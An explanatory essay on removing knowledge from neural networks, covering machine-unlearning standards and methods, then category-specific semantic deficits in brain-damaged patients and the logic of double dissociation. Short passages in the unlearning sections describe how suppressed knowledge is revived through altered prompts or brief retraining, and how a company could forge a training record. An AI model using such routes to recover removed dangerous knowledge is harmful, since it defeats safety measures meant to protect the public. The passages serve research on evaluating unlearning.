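# Can one piece of knowledge be removed from a network that stores everything in the same weights?

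## What would it mean to remove one piece of knowledge from a network?

A neural network is a system of many simple connected units that learns from examples. Today's language models are built on artificial neural networks, which take their name and rough design from the nerve cells of the brain. A trained network stores many kinds of information, from the capital of France to the way a sonnet rhymes, in the same set of connections. Someone who wants to remove one piece of information, such as a private address or a recipe for a pathogen, therefore cannot delete a separate entry for it, as they could in a database. Neurologists encountered a version of this problem much earlier, in patients who seemed to have lost their knowledge of one kind of thing, such as animals, but kept most of the rest.

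### How a network stores things

Each unit in an artificial network takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples to reduce the network's errors. Afterwards the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so any knowledge that persists between uses must be stored in the weights. A language model is a network, often with billions of weights, trained to predict the next piece of text.

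The simplest way to store things is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, and the term also covers schemes that reserve a small group of units for one thing. If one unit stands for chimpanzees and another for gorillas, you can remove chimpanzees simply by deleting their unit.

In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Suppose units A, B and C are active for chimpanzees, and A, B and D for gorillas. We can teach the network that chimpanzees like onions by adding 1 to the weight from each active unit to an output for "likes onions". A chimpanzee now drives that output to 3, and a gorilla drives it to 2, though nobody taught the network anything about gorillas. Hinton and colleagues, who used these animals as an example,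 observed that people generalise in the same way. They called the effect generalisation when it helps and interference when it harms.

We could try to remove the chimpanzee fact by subtracting all three 1s, but that also removes the guess about gorillas. If we instead set only the weight from C back to zero, both apes score 2, so nothing specific to chimpanzees remains, but a general leaning towards apes eating onions does. The arithmetic doesn't determine which of these changes counts as removing the fact.

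A network can use distributed storage without spreading each piece of knowledge across all its weights. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain or a large network to have separate modules for very different jobs, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this design as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

A layer of a network has as many dimensions as it has units, and researchers often treat a feature of the input, such as "is in French", as a direction in that space, meaning a fixed mixture of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the name superposition to the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of the directions to overlap. In the smallest example, from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), a single number stores two features. It rises by 1 if the text is in French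 and falls by 1 if the text mentions a dog. Reading positive values as French and negative values as dogs gives the wrong answer only when both features are present, because the number is then zero. If each feature appears independently in one text in a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand texts.

Setting that number to zero removes both features. Setting only its positive values to zero would remove French and leave the dogs as readable as before. So selective removal can be possible even when features share storage, though how often it works depends on the algebra of overlapping storage. A unit can also respond to several features whose directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored at right angles and then rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but rotating the space back separates them perfectly.

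### Four ways of taking something away

Four kinds of intervention could stop a brain or a network from producing a fact it has learned, such as the invented fact that Joan Pettifer, keeper of the Skarrow lighthouse, had a tame heron.

A lesion is damage to part of a brain, or a simulation of that damage in a network, made by deleting or disturbing units or connections. In patients, lesions happen by accident, through a stroke or an infection for example, so researchers don't choose what is destroyed and have to find out afterwards what the patient has lost.

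In ablation, a researcher switches off one component or direction in a trained network to learn what it does from what changes. The researcher can switch the part back on afterward. Shi and colleagues rank ablation well above reading a feature off the activations, because a network may carry information that it never uses.

In model editing, an engineer replaces a chosen fact, such as that Pettifer kept an otter, by changing the weights so that the model gives a different answer about it.

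Unlearning is meant to delete chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It usually requires a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples on which the model must still perform well. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common method. It reverses the training objective on the forget set, making that text less probable, and trains normally on the retain set to limit collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that was meant to stay.

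The labels describe what a method is intended to do, which can differ from what it does. An edit that installs the otter may leave the heron recoverable, and a method presented as unlearning may only teach the model to answer "I don't know". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that are often both called unlearning: removing the effect of training data from a model, and suppressing certain content in its outputs. Suppression keeps knowledge out of the outputs but leaves a trace of it in the weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for language models by which goal their designers intended, and reports evidence that many of the methods meant for removal behave like suppression.

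### Three standards of removal

How much has to go before the heron counts as removed? Three standards are in use, often without anyone saying which.

1. The output standard: the model no longer produces the fact when asked.
2. The trace standard: nobody can find the fact inside the model or quickly revive it.
3. The retraining standard: the model is as if it had never been trained on the fact.

Shankar and colleagues divide the field in nearly the same way, into behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting. Their middle level is easier to meet than the trace standard because it includes cases where knowledge has weakened inside the model but someone could still partly recover it.

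The retraining standard has the most precise definition. Let R be all the training data except the forget set. Training is partly random, so training on R can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained on R alone. Since that is rarely attainable for large models, most researchers settle for a distribution within some tolerance of the retrained one. In one popular version, the probability of any set of outcomes under unlearning may be at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the phrase "machine unlearning" for this guarantee and call everything else suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, but common usage is much looser.

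In the lighthouse example, suppose that forty web pages in the training data mention the heron, and that a company has trained its model to answer "I don't know" to questions about Pettifer's pets. A tester asks what animal she kept, gets "I don't know", and records that the model meets the output standard.

A second tester looks inside the model and finds that it fails the trace standard. She trains a probe, a small program that reads a property off the model's activations, on other lighthouse keepers and their animals. When she runs it on Pettifer's name, it returns "heron". She then trains the model briefly on five true sentences about Pettifer's childhood, none of which mentions a bird, and the model gives its old answer again.

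The company's model also fails the retraining standard, and its answers are enough to show this. An otherwise identical model trained without the forty pages would predict that Pettifer had a cat, as it would for any lighthouse keeper. The company's model fails to answer only when the keeper is Pettifer. Yoon and colleagues make the general point that a blanket refusal can earn a perfect score on a test of forgetting while moving the model away from its retrained counterpart.

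The story is made up, but Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a similar gap between tests in a controlled study. Standard tests suggested that the models had forgotten, but altered questions and strategic prompts suggested they had not.

A network can meet the retraining standard and still fail the output standard, so the three standards don't quite form a ranking with retraining at the top. Suppose Pettifer's cousin wrote a memoir that mentions the heron, and nobody put it in the forget set. The retrained twin is trained on the memoir and answers "heron". It meets the retraining standard by definition but fails the output standard. Bogen and colleagues give a real case from image generation. The CommonCanvas model had no in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse in its training data, only personal photographs in which the character happened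 to appear, and it could still generate images of him on request.

The trace standard also requires a comparison with the twin, because any capable model will learn a fact about a heron after a few repetitions. Fast relearning, meaning the quick return of lost performance after further training, is therefore evidence of a surviving trace only if the twin would have been slower, or if the new training material did not contain the fact.

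### Who needs which standard

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering trained models, though Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute this. If a law requires deletion from the model, filtering the model's outputs is not enough. Copyright is often less demanding. Shankar and colleagues judge suppression sufficient when the concern is that users will extract protected text word for word.

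For dangerous knowledge they require true forgetting, because an attacker who holds the weights can undo anything less. Suppression does seem inadequate for that reason, but retraining without the dangerous documents may not be enough either, since a model can work out from ordinary chemistry what the deleted papers spelled out. Bogen and colleagues stress that removal works on discrete pieces of data and cannot target something as general as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Someone worried about weapons wants the model to lose the ability, wherever it came from, and retraining without particular documents does not guarantee that.

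### Three questions in one

The question of whether one piece of knowledge can be removed from a network is three separate questions, and a "no" to one is easy to mistake for a "no" to the others.

A piece of knowledge may not have clear boundaries. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with Spiderman. Deleting only the official pictures would leave pictures of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far too much.

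The item to remove could be defined by the forget set, which here is the forty web pages. That definition is precise, but it identifies documents rather than the fact about the heron. The fact remains in the cousin's memoir after the pages are gone. And if the pages also taught the model how lighthouses work, the retraining standard requires removing that knowledge too, to the extent that the twin lacks it. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence, but a company that wanted to remove only the fact about the heron probably would not.

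One question is whether any change to the weights would remove the item and nothing else. For a set of documents, the answer is yes, because retraining without them produces such weights. For a fact, the question is still open, and much of the dispute about brains and networks depends on it. A second, practical question is whether anyone can find the right weights without retraining.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved a limit on how closely unlearning can match retraining. Their proof uses two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then given identical backwards training on a forget set. The difference between the models' predictions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they cannot both end up close to the same retrained model. In experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion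 weights, the results of unlearning also depended on training order. The effect on accuracy in school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between orderings, and forgetting was generally slowest when the forget set had come last in training.

The result applies only to methods that use the forget set alone. It also requires both models to match the same twin, though it would arguably be fairer to give each a twin with its own training order. It still shows that a method without information about a model's history cannot guarantee that every model it receives will meet the retraining standard.

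Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a network's weights alone cannot prove that it has unlearned particular data. Training moves the weights in small steps, each computed from a handful of examples, and a different handful can produce almost the same step. A dishonest company could therefore leave its model unchanged and write a false training record that omits the disputed data but still leads to that model. They concluded that only a procedure open to outside audit can show that unlearning took place.

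Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) answered in *The Measure of Deception* that such forgeries are harder to conceal than they seem. They proved that the share of the data space that can imitate a given training step shrinks toward zero as the required match gets closer. A forger would therefore need very unusual examples, which statistical tests on the claimed training data could detect. These tests help an auditor who can see the training record, but not someone who has only the weights.

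The output and trace standards avoid this difficulty because they concern what the weights do now, whatever their history. But failing to find the knowledge proves little. In the example of French and dogs, a linear probe accounts for only half the variation in whether a text is French, however rare the two features are, while a slightly more sophisticated probe recovers almost all of it. The evidence is even weaker for a brain, which has no twin and no training record. For most of the field's history, researchers had little to go on beyond the patient's answers and the site of the damage.

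## Can brain damage take away one category of knowledge?

In 1946 the neurologist J. M. Nielsen described a patient, C.H.C., who had far more trouble identifying inanimate objects than living things, and another, Flora D., who had the opposite problem. Such reports were mostly anecdotes until Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice measured the loss with formal tests. In *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (1984), they studied four people who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection that often damages both temporal lobes, the regions behind the ears. All four had a category-specific deficit, a loss of knowledge that is much worse for one kind of thing than for others.

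### Four patients

Two of the patients could still speak fluently, so Warrington and Shallice studied them most closely. J.B.R. was a 23-year-old electronics student, and S.B.Y. was a 48-year-old naval officer. Both had severe amnesia and did not know the date or where they were. But their intelligence scores were in the average range, and both could match a photograph of an object from an ordinary angle to one from an odd angle, so poor eyesight could not explain their later test results.

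The main test used 96 coloured pictures, half of animals and plants and half of inanimate objects. The names in the two halves were about equally common. Each man named or described every picture, then defined each name when he heard it. Three judges accepted any answer that conveyed the core of the idea, but gave no credit for the broad category alone, such as "animal" for a duck.

| Percentage identified | Living things, from pictures | Living things, from spoken names | Objects, from pictures | Objects, from spoken names |
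|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 6 | 8 | 90 | 79 |
| S.B.Y. | 0 | 0 | 75 | 52 |

J.B.R. defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but he did not know what a parrot was and could say only that an ostrich was "unusual". S.B.Y. called a submarine a "ship that goes underneath sea", but he thought a wasp was a "bird that flies" and holly was "what you drink".

J.B.R. also had trouble with food, identifying 20% of foods from pictures, compared with 87% of objects. When the researchers showed him real foods and objects and asked him to mime what people do with them, he succeeded with 20% of the foods and 65% of the objects, so his trouble was not just in finding words.

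The other two patients, K.B. and I.N.G., spoke too poorly to give definitions. They heard a word and pointed to one of five pictures, all from the same category, so guessing would give 20%. K.B. scored 45% on animals, 55% on foods and 85% on objects. I.N.G. scored 80%, 85% and 97%. J.B.R. also took this test, more than two years after the others, and got 67% of the animals right. The pictures came from children's books and there were few items, but he plainly still knew something about animals, even though he could define almost none.

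The loss did not match the division between living and nonliving things either. J.B.R. tried to define twelve words from each of 26 categories. He got ten right in each of clothing, furniture and vehicles, and none in flowers, fruit, trees or vegetables. But he also defined only one precious stone, two fabrics and two musical instruments. A healthy person of the same age and occupation defined eight, eight and twelve. J.B.R. defined ten body parts, although these belong to living things. He also defined six animals, which was not significantly fewer than expected from his general performance on words of that frequency.

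S.B.Y. had another gap, which was unrelated to whether things were alive. He could define 94% of the less common abstract words on one list but only 50% of the less common concrete ones. He explained malice as showing "bad will against somebody", but described a frog as an animal that was "not trained".

### Lost, or only out of reach?

A patient who cannot say what a parrot is may have lost the knowledge or may be unable to get at it. This is the same distinction as the one between the trace standard and the output standard. Warrington and Shallice tried to tell the two cases apart by looking at whether a patient failed consistently. If the knowledge is gone, the patient should fail on the same items every time, but if it survives and is hard to reach, the failed items should vary from one test to the next.

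J.B.R. saw the same forty drawings twice in one day and mostly succeeded and failed on the same ones. Agreement between the two sessions was 0.61, on a scale where perfect agreement is 0.71. S.B.Y. was also consistent, though less so, at 0.48 over ten days. Warrington and Shallice took this as evidence that the knowledge itself had degraded. Agreement between results for a picture and for its spoken name was usually much weaker, and they inferred that the brain has separate visual and verbal stores, so a person could lose knowledge of a thing from one and keep it in the other.

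However, most of the forty drawings showed inanimate objects. Both men scored so close to zero on living things that nobody could measure their consistency, and Warrington and Shallice acknowledged that their argument strictly applied only to objects. So the best evidence for a real loss of stored knowledge concerns objects, the category the patients had mostly kept.

The reverse cases are even less clear on this point. In 1983, Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy described V.E.R., a patient who understood the names of foods, animals and plants but had difficulty with the names of objects. Their 1987 paper, *Categories of knowledge*, added Y.O.T., a woman with a severe loss of language. On matching tests she did worse with objects than with foods or living things, and worse with small objects that people handle than with large man-made ones. Her errors were inconsistent and varied with the pace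 of testing. Warrington and McCarthy concluded that her problem was mainly one of access, the same diagnosis they had given V.E.R. in the title of their 1983 paper, *Category Specific Access Dysphasia*. In both women, the damage may therefore have acted more like suppression than removal.

### Are animals simply harder?

Patients may seem to lose one category of knowledge only because the test items in that category are harder. Most people see a wallet more often than a flamingo, and many animals have unusual names and are complicated to draw. If brain damage makes every task harder, patients will fail first on rare, unfamiliar and complicated items. A test in which most of those items are animals will then show a category effect even if patients haven't lost knowledge of animals in particular. Mahon and Caramazza (2009), in *Concepts and Categories*, accept that items picked at random from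 different categories often differ in these ways. Familiarity also differs between men and women, so familiarity ratings from one sex can be misleading for the other.

Warrington and Shallice had anticipated some of this. They balanced their lists for word frequency and gave S.B.Y. drawings with published familiarity ratings. After they adjusted for both familiarity and frequency, he was still much better at objects (60% from pictures) than at animals (13%) or foods (25%). The patients' poor results on foods also count against the objection, because healthy people rated foods the most familiar items for a given word frequency.

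Stronger evidence comes from giving identical pictures to patients with opposite problems. In *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, Hillis and Caramazza (1991) showed the same 144 drawings from ten categories to J.J., who had had a stroke, and P.S., who had suffered a blow to the head. Both had damage mainly in the left temporal lobe. Six months after the injuries, J.J. named 91% of the animals and 20% of everything else. P.S. named 39% of the animals, 25% of the vegetables and about 90% of the rest. P.S.'s trouble with animals is unlikely to mean that those pictures were harder, because J.J. named them much better than the others.

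These losses were not total or permanent. P.S. could still judge whether a spoken word matched a picture for 93% of the animals, compared with 100% for most other things, so his ability to name animals was much more impaired than his ability to recognise their names. Seven months later, J.J. could name every animal and between 58% and 70% of the items in most other categories. He had been referred for language therapy soon after his stroke, and the tests cannot show how much of this knowledge he recovered and how much he relearned.

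Capitani and colleagues (2003) reviewed the published cases in *What Are the Facts of Category-Specific Deficits?* and judged fewer than half of them interpretable. Of the 79 informative cases, 61 were worse on biological kinds and 18 on artefacts (things people make). The categories the review upheld were animals, fruit and vegetables, and artefacts. These counts are a poor guide to how often each loss occurs, since doctors write up the patients who strike them as unusual, but 18 artefact cases are too many to dismiss as flukes.

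Capitani and colleagues attributed the odd groupings in Warrington's patients, such as impaired knowledge of musical instruments along with animals, to poorly matched items. Gainotti (2015), in *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization*, disagrees, citing Dixon and colleagues (2000), who found the same grouping with lists matched for familiarity, frequency and complexity. The dispute matters because the competing explanations of category-specific deficits treat these exceptions very differently.

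### Sensory and functional knowledge

Warrington and her colleagues proposed that the brain separates information about how things look, feel and sound from information about what they are for, rather than sorting knowledge by category. Categories depend on these two kinds of information to different degrees. To tell a strawberry from a raspberry, you need colour, texture and shape, while chalk, crayons and pencils differ mainly in what people write on with them. Damage to sensory knowledge would then impair knowledge of living things and foods most, and damage to functional knowledge would impair knowledge of objects, even though no part of the brain would be reserved for either group.

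This explains some of J.B.R.'s exceptions fairly well. Rubies and emeralds have much the same use, and so do many fabrics, so people have to tell them apart by sight or touch. Warrington and Shallice admitted that the idea was hard to apply to weather or landforms, both of which J.B.R. still knew about, and they regarded his scores on musical instruments and body parts as anomalies. Later supporters argued that people know instruments by their sound and body parts by what they do with them.

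Mahon and Caramazza list three things that should follow from the simple version of the theory, and evidence against each.

1. Animals and plants should fail together, since both depend on sensory knowledge. But some patients have lost mainly animals, and others mainly fruit and vegetables.
2. A patient who is bad at animals should be worse on their appearance than on other facts about them. Many such patients do equally badly on both.
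3. A patient who has lost visual knowledge should be worse at living things. One patient knew less about how things looked than about what they did, but was if anything slightly worse on nonliving things.

Gainotti's defence is that the original division was too crude. Some closely studied patients lost more visual than functional knowledge of living things, though critics have questioned the methods of several of those studies. It is also unclear what counts as a "functional" fact about a wild animal, and the definition can change the result. Farah and McClelland (1991) asked healthy people to underline visual and functional descriptions in dictionary entries, counting as functional only what a thing does or is for. Visual descriptions were much more dominant for living things than for artefacts. When Caramazza and Shelton repeated the exercise but counted everything that was not sensory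 as functional, the difference was not significant.

Newer versions of the theory therefore divide knowledge more finely, into types such as colour, movement, taste, sound and handling. This could explain why brain damage can impair knowledge of fruit and animals separately, since colour and taste matter more for fruit. When Gainotti and others asked healthy people to rate their sources of knowledge, they rated vision highest for every category, followed by the other senses for living things and actions for artefacts.

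But some patients have lost knowledge of fruit and vegetables without a particular loss of colour knowledge, and others have lost knowledge of colours without being especially bad at fruit. The reasoning also has a gap, because information that distinguishes two categories may not distinguish the members of one. Movement may separate animals from tools, but most of these patients can still tell an animal from a tool and just can't say which animal it is.

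### Evolved systems

Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, proposed that the brain itself is divided by category. On their account, recognising predators and food quickly helped our ancestors survive, so evolution would have produced separate neural systems for them. Mahon and Caramazza list only a few possible domains: animals, plants, other people and perhaps tools. Each domain would be close to a module, meaning a separable component with one function, though storage inside it could still be distributed.

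If this is right, losses should follow those boundaries, and a patient who loses a domain should lose every sort of knowledge about it. Caramazza and Shelton's patient EW fits well. She was worse at naming animals than objects or fruit and vegetables. She also had trouble with questions such as whether a whale has legs, but not with similar questions about other things. When deciding whether a picture showed a real or an invented thing, she again had difficulty only with animals.

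J.B.R.'s loss of knowledge about gemstones and fabrics is hard to explain by evolved systems for particular categories, since nobody supposes that evolution gave us a system for gemstones. A supporter can answer that his lesions were large and may have damaged neighbouring systems, causing separate losses at the same time. Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza (2003) offered some support for this in *Category-specific semantic deficits do not reflect the sensory/functional organization of the brain*. Their patient had lost knowledge of living things but kept knowledge of materials, foodstuffs and drinks, which people also know largely through the senses, so the two losses need not occur together. But a theory that can attribute any unexpected combination of losses to neighbouring damage is difficult to refute with evidence from patients alone.

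Some of the best evidence for evolved systems therefore comes from people without brain damage. In sighted people, one part of the visual system responds more to animals and another more to artefacts. Mahon and colleagues (2009) found the same arrangement in people blind from birth, who heard the names of animals and artefacts and judged their sizes. These people had never seen that animals and artefacts look different, so visual experience can't have produced the arrangement in them. Gainotti replies that researchers still dispute what such results mean, and concludes that the evidence is not yet enough to choose between inborn and experience-based accounts.

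### Correlated features

Another group of theories doesn't assume separate stores of either kind. In a distributed store, properties that occur together can support one another after damage, and isolated ones are more fragile. Most things with eyes also have legs, breathe and move, but a tiger's stripes go with very little else. An artefact's distinctive shape, by contrast, usually goes with a distinctive use, as a saw's teeth go with cutting.

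In the version developed by Lorraine Tyler and Helen Moss, moderate damage therefore removes knowledge of a tiger's stripes before knowledge of its legs, so the patient knows only that a tiger is some sort of animal. J.B.R. showed much the same pattern, giving the right broad category for 90% of the living things he heard named but identifying only 8% of them. On this account, artefacts should become the worse category only after very severe damage, when the patient knows little except the properties that many animals share.

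J.J.'s case is hard to explain this way. He could name few artefacts, so his damage should have been severe enough to leave him knowing only what animals have in common. But he could not have named 91% of the animals individually with only that knowledge. Mahon and Caramazza (2003) also objected that brain scans show different regions responding to different categories, which should not happen if one system handles them all. However, a single system can have regions that contribute more to some things than to others, which weakens this objection. Laiacona and colleagues considered their patient's pattern compatible with both a correlated-features account and evolved systems.

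The three theories have different implications for removing one category from a network. If animals have their own system, you could in principle remove it. If sensory knowledge has its own store, removing that store would harm knowledge of animals most, but would also take away knowledge of gemstones and the colour of a fire engine. If there is only one store with correlated features, damage can affect one category more than others because of how its members resemble one another, but there is no part you could cut out cleanly.

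### A boy who never learned about animals

All the patients so far had learned about animals as children and lost the knowledge as adults. Decades of experience might have gathered that knowledge into its own part of the brain, even if it wasn't separate at first. Researchers could test this with a boy known as Adam, whose brain was damaged when he was one day old. Farah and Rabinowitz (2003) examined him at sixteen. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, report that he answered questions about living things at chance level, while his knowledge of nonliving things was normal or nearly so. He had difficulty both with what living things look like and with other facts about them.

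Adam also had great trouble recognising faces. Farah, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared his condition to the face blindness that some adults develop after brain damage (*Early Commitment of Neural Substrates for Face Recognition*).

Adam's surviving tissue could learn about tools and furniture, but in sixteen years it never learned about animals. Farah and Rabinowitz inferred that the distinction between living and nonliving things, and the location of knowledge about living things, are "specified in the human genome". This conclusion is surprising coming from Farah, whose 1991 work with McClelland had turned the sensory and functional theory into a working network model.

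Laurence and Margolis, two philosophers who argue that much of the mind's structure is innate, use Adam's case as evidence that the brain can reorganise itself only within limits. They contrast cases like his with that of EB, a boy who lost the left half of his brain at two and a half and had nearly normal language by fourteen. EB's new language areas were in the right hemisphere, mirroring the usual locations in the left. Adam had damage on both sides, which may be why no mirror-image region could take over.

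Someone who favours experience can explain Adam's scores differently. A child who cannot tell one animal from another by sight may never form a stable idea of a horse to which he can attach facts, so a visual problem could become a wider problem with knowledge of animals. But children born blind do learn about animals, which suggests that bad vision alone is not enough, unless misleading vision is worse for learning than none. A more promising reply is that the genome fixes only the connections between regions. Gainotti discusses evidence that inborn connections help bring together the information on which each category depends. The damage could then have destroyed the only place where the information needed for animals was combined, even if the genome had not reserved that place for animals.

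Laurence and Margolis would count some versions of that reply as nativist, because their definition of nativism covers inborn learning systems for particular subjects as well as inborn concepts. The disagreement is partly about how specific an inborn bias must be to count as nativist. Adam is also only one case. His case is good evidence that not every part of the brain can store every kind of knowledge, but much weaker evidence that humans evolved a separate system for living things in particular.

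Adam also differs from the other patients because, as far as anyone knows, he never had the missing knowledge, so there was no old trace to revive. J.B.R. had knowledge and then lost it or lost access to it, whereas Adam lacked the capacity to acquire a body of knowledge from ordinary experience.

### The size of what goes missing

Even the narrowest well-supported losses in these patients are broad, covering all animals, all fruit and vegetables, or the people a patient once knew. Y.O.T.'s trouble with small objects that people handle was a division within artefacts, but it still covered many things. None of these patients lost a single fact, such as that tigers have stripes, while keeping everything else they knew about tigers.

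The boundaries of the lost categories are also not sharp. P.S. lost knowledge of vegetables as well as animals, and was somewhat worse at fruit and vehicles than at his best categories. I.N.G. could still point to the right animal four times out of five. Patients often keep the broad category when they lose its members, so they may know that a dog is an animal but not which one. Most patients also had other impairments, from dense amnesia to difficulty reading, as one would expect from a stroke or an infection, whose damage follows blood vessels and tissue rather than the categories in any theory.

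Lesions of this size can't show whether single facts are stored in separate places. Even if the brain kept each fact in its own small group of cells, a stroke would destroy thousands of those groups at once. The tests would also miss a smaller loss. Warrington and Shallice gave their patients lists of a few dozen items per category and counted the failures. A man who had forgotten only that ostriches can't fly might never have seen a neurologist, and if tested he would have scored nearly full marks.

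## Does a double dissociation show that two kinds of knowledge are stored apart?

In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run a maze until each made ten runs in a row without an error, then removed part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer). Ten days after the operation he began retraining them, counting each rat's errors until it met the same standard or had made 150 runs. The memory loss depended on how much cortex he had removed and, within wide limits, not on where. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) concluded that memory is "a property of the total mass of tissue".

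If Lashley was right, no cut could remove the maze habit and spare other habits stored in the same way. But he did not think every habit worked like the maze habit. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark when he destroyed the area striata, and kept it when he damaged any other part of the cortex.

The location of the damage seems to have mattered even in the maze experiments. Lashley had reported that no rat with less than 10% of its cortex destroyed lost the habit to a significant degree, wherever the damage was. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, re-examined the published figures and found five rats with lesions of about 10 or 11% that made significantly more errors after the operation. All five had damage only in the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the brain. Among rats with lesions of 12 to 15%, five with damage in that region got worse, and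 four with little or none there did not. Four rats are too few to show that damage elsewhere is harmless. The size of the lesion clearly mattered too, since rats that had lost just under 5% of their cortex in the same region showed no deficit.

Lashley also compared mazes of different difficulty. Any lesion of more than about 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's learned habit of running a complex maze, while rats that had lost as much as half could still run a simpler one. A rat missing 30% would therefore fail in the complex maze and succeed in the simpler one. This wouldn't show that the rat stored the two mazes separately, because the complex maze may need more cortex.

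### Why one patient is not enough

Hans-Lukas Teuber, a neuropsychologist, faced the same difficulty in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. Suppose a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch. The temporal lobes may serve only vision, or they may serve both senses, with vision more easily impaired. To decide between these explanations, Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but not with vision.

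Teuber called such a pair a double dissociation. More generally, the term means two cases in which one is much more impaired on task A than on task B, and the other shows the reverse.

1. The first patient has trouble with vision but not with touch, so vision depends on something at the site of that patient's damage.
2. Touch might depend on the same thing and simply need less of it.
3. The second patient has trouble with touch but not with vision. If touch were only the less demanding task, damage bad enough to disrupt it should have disrupted vision too.
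4. So each task depends on something that the other can do without.

This conclusion leaves open how much the two tasks have in common. They could share nearly everything.

Later researchers dropped the requirement that the patients have damage in different places. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that they wanted to learn about the components of the mind, whereas Teuber had wanted to learn about the regions of the brain. Some of their early successes came from memory research. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. The case of H.M. was consistent with this theory. After a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events.

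K.F., who had suffered a severe head injury, could repeat only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned pairs of words normally. The old theory did not allow anyone to have poor short-term memory and good long-term memory, and when Elizabeth Warrington described the case to Tim Shallice, he told her that it was theoretically impossible. The case led researchers to favour theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for speech. K.F.'s case alone provided most of the evidence against the old theory, but H.M., who showed the opposite pattern, was needed to rule out the possibility that long-term memory was just the easier of the two.

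### What the inference takes for granted

Davies lists three assumptions behind arguments of this kind: modularity, universality and subtractivity.

Modularity here means only that the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the traditional picture as a set of discrete components, each with its own function, connected by pathways.

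Universality means that all healthy people have the same mental components. It lets researchers treat two patients as evidence about one kind of mind. Without it, the patients' minds might have been organised differently before either was injured.

Subtractivity is the assumption that brain damage can remove or impair components and pathways but cannot add new ones. A patient who finds a new way of doing a task does not violate it, as long as the new method uses existing components. EB, the boy who lost the left half of his brain and developed language areas in the right half, is harder to reconcile with it. The assumption is probably safest for adults tested soon after an injury.

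Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, challenged what she called the locality assumption, which is closely related to subtractivity and holds that undamaged components go on working as they did before. She thought it was probably false in general, because the parts of the brain interact. One of her examples was the loss of knowledge about living things. Many patients with this loss know as little about what animals do as about how they look. If damage has only local effects, this seems to require a separate store for animals. But if recalling what an animal does normally requires some help from knowledge of its appearance, damage to visual knowledge could cause both problems, even if the brain had no separate store for animals.

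Plaut (1994) stated his answer in his title, *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*. Bischof (1997), in *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, complained that people on both sides had used "locality" and "modularity" interchangeably. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) agreed with Farah about locality but argued that giving up the assumption does not require accepting distributed representations. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how Farah's computational models were supposed to violate the assumption.

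Part of the trouble is that "working as before" can mean following the same rules or producing the same outputs. If you delete one unit from an artificial network, the weights between the other units stay the same, so each of those units still follows its old rule. But any unit that used to receive signals from the deleted one now gets different inputs and may produce the wrong output. A researcher who infers a missing store from a patient's wrong answers has to assume that the outputs of the other components are unaffected, which is less plausible than assuming only that those components still follow the same rules.

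### One store that looks like two

Suppose that two tasks draw on a single resource, and that brain damage reduces how much of it a patient has.

| | Resource left | Score on Task I | Score on Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 80 | 95 |
| Patient B | 40% | 60 | 20 |

Patient A is better at Task II and Patient B is better at Task I, so this looks like a double dissociation, even though there is only one store. Performance on Task I falls steadily, by 5 points for each tenth of the resource lost. Performance on Task II barely falls with mild damage, then collapses as the damage increases. Shallice called a pattern produced this way a resource artefact.

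Psychologists had often argued that a single resource could not produce a double dissociation. *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?* (Ganis and Chater, 1991) sets out their reasoning. If Task I needs more of the resource than Task II, then damage bad enough to harm Task II must harm Task I even more. This is true if the same task is more demanding at every level of damage, but in the table, mild damage harms Task I more and severe damage harms Task II more.

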